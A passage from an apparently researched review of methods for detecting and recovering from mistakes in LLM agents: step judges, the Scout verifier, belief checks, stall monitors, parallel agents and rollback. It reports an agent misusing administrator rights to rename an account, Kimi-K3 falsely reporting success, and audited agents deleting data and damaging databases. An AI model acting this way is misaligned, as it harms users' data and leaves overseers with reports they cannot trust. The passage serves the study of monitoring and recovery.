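Rahman and colleagues tested how well judges can tell whether a run contains a mistake, and the best scores were only slightly higher than those from flagging every run. They used the F1 score, which rewards catching faulty runs and penalizes false alarms. The best scores were 88.2% on command-line runs and 69.9% on software runs. Flagging every run would have scored 85.7% and 67.5%, because three quarters of the command-line runs and about half of the software runs contained a mistake. GPT-5.5, the best judge on software,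 caught 82% of the faulty runs but also flagged about 55% of the clean ones. Claude Opus 4.6 flagged about 17% of the clean runs but caught 32% of the faulty ones.

Scout, the small model that Rahman and colleagues trained for this job, has 4 billion parameters. It learned from 1,904 runs in which every step had a label, correct or incorrect. Gemini 3 Flash wrote an explanation for each set of labels, and Scout learned to produce such explanations along with a verdict on every step. Reinforcement learning then rewarded verdicts that matched the labels. For a faulty run, the main part of the reward is

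$$R_c \times R_i,$$

where $R_c$ is the share of correct steps that Scout accepts and $R_i$ is the share of wrong steps that it catches. A model that accepts every step gets $1 \times 0 = 0$. If the reward were the average of the two shares, the same model would get 0.5 without catching anything.

Rahman and colleagues report that Scout located first mistakes better than the much larger judges. It also worked on science runs, which it was not trained on.

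### Choosing among several runs

Scout can also pick the best of several finished runs. Rahman and colleagues had an average of five runs for each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, and for each task they kept the one Scout rated most likely to be correct. This gave a success rate of 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6, a difference of seven or eight tasks. When Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the runs instead, the rate was 84.3%.

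The gain on SWE-bench Verified was much smaller. Selection with Scout solved 78.0% of the tasks, compared with 75.6% for a single attempt by Claude Opus 4.6 and 76.8% for one by Gemini 3.5 Flash.

Scout scores each run only after it ends, so the gain from this procedure comes from choosing a run that ended well, not from helping an agent recover. If each of five runs independently has a 30% chance of success, at least one succeeds 83% of the time, and a perfect selector would find it. But if the instructions lead all five agents to the same false premise, the selector has no good run to choose.

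Selection also requires five full runs plus the review, and each run needs its own copy of the environment. Five agents working in a company's real chat program could send five misdirected messages before Scout could compare their runs.

Rahman and colleagues suggest that a model like Scout could flag a mistake during a run so that the agent can back out. They did not test this, and judging a step may be harder before its results are known. A warning may also not be enough. In tests by Dokme and colleagues, a warning hardly helped GPT-6.1-sol recover, but a repair plan did.

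### Checking beliefs against the environment

An agent can also check its beliefs before it acts on them. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, propose a method called EnvProbe for deciding what to check. The agent keeps a list of beliefs, such as whether a tool is available or a door is locked. Before each action, the method gives every belief $i$ a score,

$$\rho_i = c_i + d_i + s_i + u_i.$$

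Here $c_i$ is the belief's importance to the task, $d_i$ is how directly the next action depends on it, $s_i$ grows with the time since the last check, and $u_i$ is the agent's reported uncertainty. If the highest score passes a threshold, the agent looks up the true value and plans again. Each check uses one of the agent's limited steps.

The first two terms matter most for false premises. An agent that is confidently wrong reports little uncertainty, so a method guided by uncertainty alone would skip the beliefs that most need checking. The agent in the chat run never questioned whether its message had reached Alex Turner, but that belief would still have scored high because everything the agent did next depended on it.

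Song and Cai tested the method with GPT-4o mini in three small simulated worlds. On tasks with tools that depend on one another, 43.1% of the agent's beliefs were correct at the end, compared with 31.3% when it checked at regular intervals. Leaving reported uncertainty out of the score raised the share of correct beliefs to 48.8%, but task success fell from 20.5% to 8.2%. An agent can have more correct beliefs and still finish fewer tasks, because checking uses steps it could have used for the task.

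The experiment is weak evidence for the method itself. Song and Cai report that none of the method's checks on the tool tasks corrected a wrong belief. They attribute this to a limitation in the scoring, but the source of the improvement is still unclear. In the two spatial worlds, an agent that never checked ended with more accurate beliefs (38.7%) than one that checked whatever it reported being least sure of (35.2%).

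### Keeping a record of beliefs and watching for stalls

In *Beyond Memory* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the agent acts from a written account of the current situation instead of its full history. The system, PoS (Progression of States), updates this account after every step. The account describes the relevant objects and their condition, and lists what the agent still has to find out and do. A checker, which runs on the same language model, looks for contradictions within the account and between the account and the observations. The agent then revises the account before it acts again.

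PoS also monitors progress over the last few steps. It computes a health score for each of the two lists,

$$1 - P \times \max(S, R),$$

and uses the lower one. $P$ is the share of items on the list that have stayed open throughout, $S$ is the share of steps without progress, and $R$ measures how often the same situation recurs. If every item is still open, four of the last five steps made no progress and $R$ is below 0.8, the score is $1 - 1 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. When the score is too low, PoS determines whether the agent is standing still, going in circles or doing things unrelated to its current goal. It then adds a matching instruction, for example to stop repeating an action and look for new evidence.

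With the model Qwen3.7-Plus, PoS completed 88.8% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 62.7% for an agent that read its full history. Completion fell to 73.9% without the contradiction check and to 73.1% without the response to stalls. On RCA-100, a set of 103 cases in which the agent must find out why a software system failed, PoS raised accuracy from 24.3% to 38.8% but used about five times as many tokens. GLM-5.3, a stronger model, already did well on ALFWorld and gained little there (93.3% to 97.0%), but its accuracy on RCA-100 rose from 32.0% to 49.5%.

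In *Within-Episode Failure Recovery in LLM Agents via Progress-Gated Dual-Process Routing*, Kadu and Krishnan use stalls in progress to decide when an agent should stop and diagnose the problem. In their system, DPR, a fast routine refines the agent's approach every three steps. After five low progress scores in a row, a slower routine produces a diagnosis of the failure and a fix that it has verified. DPR raised the success rate on ALFWorld from 35.1% to 75.4% with Qwen-3-8B and from 46.3% to 88.1% with GPT-5.

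Most of that gain may come from the extra computing. LATS, which searches through several possible lines of action, came within 2.7 points of DPR with Qwen-3-8B when given the same computing budget. DPR therefore uses about as much computing per task as a tree search. PivotOPD, the training method from the previous section, brought a 1.7-billion-parameter model to 73.7% on ALFWorld without any such help during the tasks. The set-ups differ, so the scores can't be used to rank the two methods, but training can evidently achieve a lot on these tasks with much less computing at run time.

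Stall detection should work well for cases like the chat run, where the agent reported for 81 turns that it was still waiting. It is less suited to a false premise that lets the agent carry on. When Kimi-K3 failed to open the restaurant's order history, it completed further steps and then reported success. A monitor that relied on the agent's own account could have recorded steady progress.

### Comparing agents that work in parallel

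Agents working separately on the same problem can expose one another's mistakes. In *ExComm* (2026), four copies of an agent each keep a plan and a list of beliefs. After every step, a separate module compares the lists. If two agents' beliefs conflict, the module uses tools such as a code interpreter to check which is right and sends the result to those agents. They add the result to their lists but keep their original beliefs, because the module can also be wrong. In one case it confused two units and wrongly corrected a valid calculation, but the agents noticed the error and still answered correctly.

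The method relies on copies of a model making different mistakes. In runs without communication, 67% to 71.5% of errors conflicted with something another agent believed at the time. All four agents shared the error in only 6% to 14% of cases. In the rest, no other agent had a view.

ExComm beat the best alternative by 5.7 points with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 5.0 points with Qwen3.5-4B on competition mathematics and GAIA, a set of questions that call for web searches and other tools. The share of errors that agents corrected before answering rose from 19.9% to 38.7% with Gemini, but only from 57.7% to 61.8% with Qwen.

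Comparing beliefs may explain little of the improved recovery. On the 2024 mathematics problems, the comparison raised Gemini's share of corrected errors from 32.6% to 33.6%. The share reached 50.6% when another module prompted agents with similar plans to try different approaches. More varied approaches may also make conflicts easier to find, so the larger gain could depend on both parts.

ExComm requires running four agents, the comparison and the checks. It took a median of 10.45 minutes per problem, compared with 7.94 minutes for eight agents working independently, although its model fees were lower. Like selection with Scout, it suits answering questions better than tasks in which every agent changes the same files or accounts.

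### Why going back can repeat the mistake

Rollback means restoring a saved state from before the mistake. It can remove damage that an agent would struggle to repair, but the agent may then repeat the mistake. In the ALFWorld replays by He and colleagues, letting Qwen3-8B choose again at the turn where it made its mistake did not help, because it had no new information.

The mistake may also be older than the saved state. If an agent's plan rests on a false premise, restoring the files but keeping the plan will lead to the same actions. Wang, Wen and colleagues estimated that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 of the 95 failed multi-agent runs described earlier. In 56 runs, the fault was judged to be in the plan, the task description or the rule for when to stop, which the restored agent would have followed again. In the other four, the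 error had already reached information shared between agents. A language model made these judgments by reading the records, and nobody reran the agents to test them.

Undoing a mistake also requires deciding how far back to go. Restoring to a point even one step too late keeps the mistake, while going back too far discards good work. GPT-5.5's estimate of where the first mistake occurred was off by more than three steps in about half of the faulty software runs, so relying on it would often restore the agent to the wrong point. False alarms would also undo correct work.

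### Going back with what the agent has learned

Rollback is more useful if the agent keeps a record of what it tried. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Recovery via Belief Updates and World Modeling for Long-Horizon Agents*, built a system called BeliefWeaver around this idea. It works alongside a command-line agent like this:

1. A language model proposes several explanations of the current failure, each with a possible repair.
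2. The system runs a diagnostic command for each explanation in a temporary copy of the environment. Another model call judges whether the result supports the explanation, contradicts it or leaves it open.
3. The agent tries the most promising repair among those whose explanation has support.
4. The task's verifier scores the result. If the score has improved, the system saves the new state. If not, it restores the old one.
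5. The record of attempts and results survives the restore. A failed repair lowers the priority of that explanation and can also change the priority of related ones.

On 113 command-line tasks, the ordinary agent scored 48.6% on average and the full system scored 53.7%. A simpler version that saved and restored states, without the diagnostic tests or the belief record, scored 51.5%, so saving and restoring alone produced more than half of the gain. Adding only the diagnostic tests to this version lowered the score to 49.8%. The test results seem to help only when the system keeps them and uses them to choose the next repair.

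The full system made 33.4 extra model calls per task, at an estimated cost of $0.55. The agent itself needed fewer steps, which saved about $0.67, so the total cost hardly changed. This result depends on a verifier that can score each attempt and checkpoints that restore reliably, and Wu, Liu and colleagues say it is unclear how well the method would work without them. Office tasks often have no such verifier, and an agent's false premise may itself make a bad result look finished.

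### What a restore cannot reach

A snapshot of a virtual machine covers only the files and programs on that machine, so restoring it does not retract a message a colleague has read, reverse a payment a bank has processed or recover a record the agent deleted from another company's service. The agent or its owner has to compensate for these effects, for example by sending a correction or asking for a refund. Some effects, such as the deletion of a file that exists nowhere else, have no remedy.

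Restoring an agent can add to the damage. Wang, Wen and colleagues cite research showing that agents restored under current frameworks can repeat actions that have already taken effect, including payments. Ordinary software guards against this by attaching a key to each request, so that the payment service can recognise and ignore a repeat. But a restored agent writes its request from scratch, perhaps with different wording or a different amount, and the new request may not match the old key. If the restore also removed the payment from the agent's history, the agent has no reason to suspect that it has already paid.

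Irreversible actions are also hard to catch in advance. Rahman and colleagues audited their runs and found 65 unsafe actions, mostly overwritten files, deleted data and damaged databases. The judging model classified 75% of them as irreversible and none as necessary for the task. In 97% of cases, the agent had not acknowledged any risk, so a rule requiring agents to ask before doing anything risky would probably have prevented few of these actions. A search for dangerous keywords would have missed 77% of them.

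Limiting what an agent can do is more dependable. The agent in the chat run could rename an account only because it had administrator rights, which it did not need to ask a colleague a question.

### Which remedy suits which mistake?

The best remedy depends mainly on whether the mistake is visible and whether anyone can reverse it.

| Mistake | Better remedy | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A visible slip that the agent can repair, such as a failed command or the wrong object in hand | Training | The environment already supplies the warning, and a trained agent needs no extra help on each task |
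| Repetition or waiting without progress | Stall detection followed by a diagnosis, or training for small models | The lack of progress is visible even if the cause is not |
| A hidden false premise that the environment could disprove | A check against the environment or an independent reviewer | The agent has no reason of its own to look |
| A bad approach in an environment that the developer can copy | Rollback with a record of what failed | A fresh start removes the damage, and the record helps to prevent a repeat |
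| Unclear or garbled instructions | Asking a person at the start | Training, rollback and extra runs all keep the same wrong task |
| An irreversible action outside the agent's machine | Restricted access, or a person's approval beforehand | No later repair is certain to work |

Estimates by Wang, Wen and colleagues broadly support the emphasis on outside checks. The researchers judged that an independent reviewer who read the evidence the agents had ignored could have caught the problem in 70 of the 95 runs. Setting the task's requirements and limits at the start would have helped in 64, and checking beliefs against the environment in 41. Human review could have helped in 31, but they never judged it the most direct remedy. The figure of 31 probably understates the value of human review, because a person's approval matters most when an agent changes something outside its test environment,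 and none of these runs did.

Asking for clarification is also useful before any damage occurs. In 12 of the 95 runs, the agents should have asked but didn't. In half of those, a managing agent had passed on a garbled version of the task. Better recovery skills would have helped the agents finish the wrong task, whereas someone who knew the original request could have corrected the instructions in a sentence.

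Researchers have tested a few combinations of training and outside help. Wu, Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model to take over much of BeliefWeaver's diagnostic work. They trained it partly on situations that its own decisions had led to. The average score rose from 53.7%, when a larger model did all of this work, to 58.4%, and the estimated cost of the larger model's calls fell from $0.55 to $0.25 per task. They did not train the agent that carried out the repairs. PALADIN trained the acting agent and let it look up stored remedies, but covered only tool faults such as timeouts.

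None of these experiments pairs an agent trained to repair its own hidden mistakes with a reviewer that finds them. ReTerm comes close to training such an agent, since its agents practise after being told that their previous attempt failed, and a reviewer like Scout could tell them this during real work. The main risk is false alarms. ReTerm's recovery tasks all start from real failures, so its agents never practise what to do when they are told that correct work has failed.
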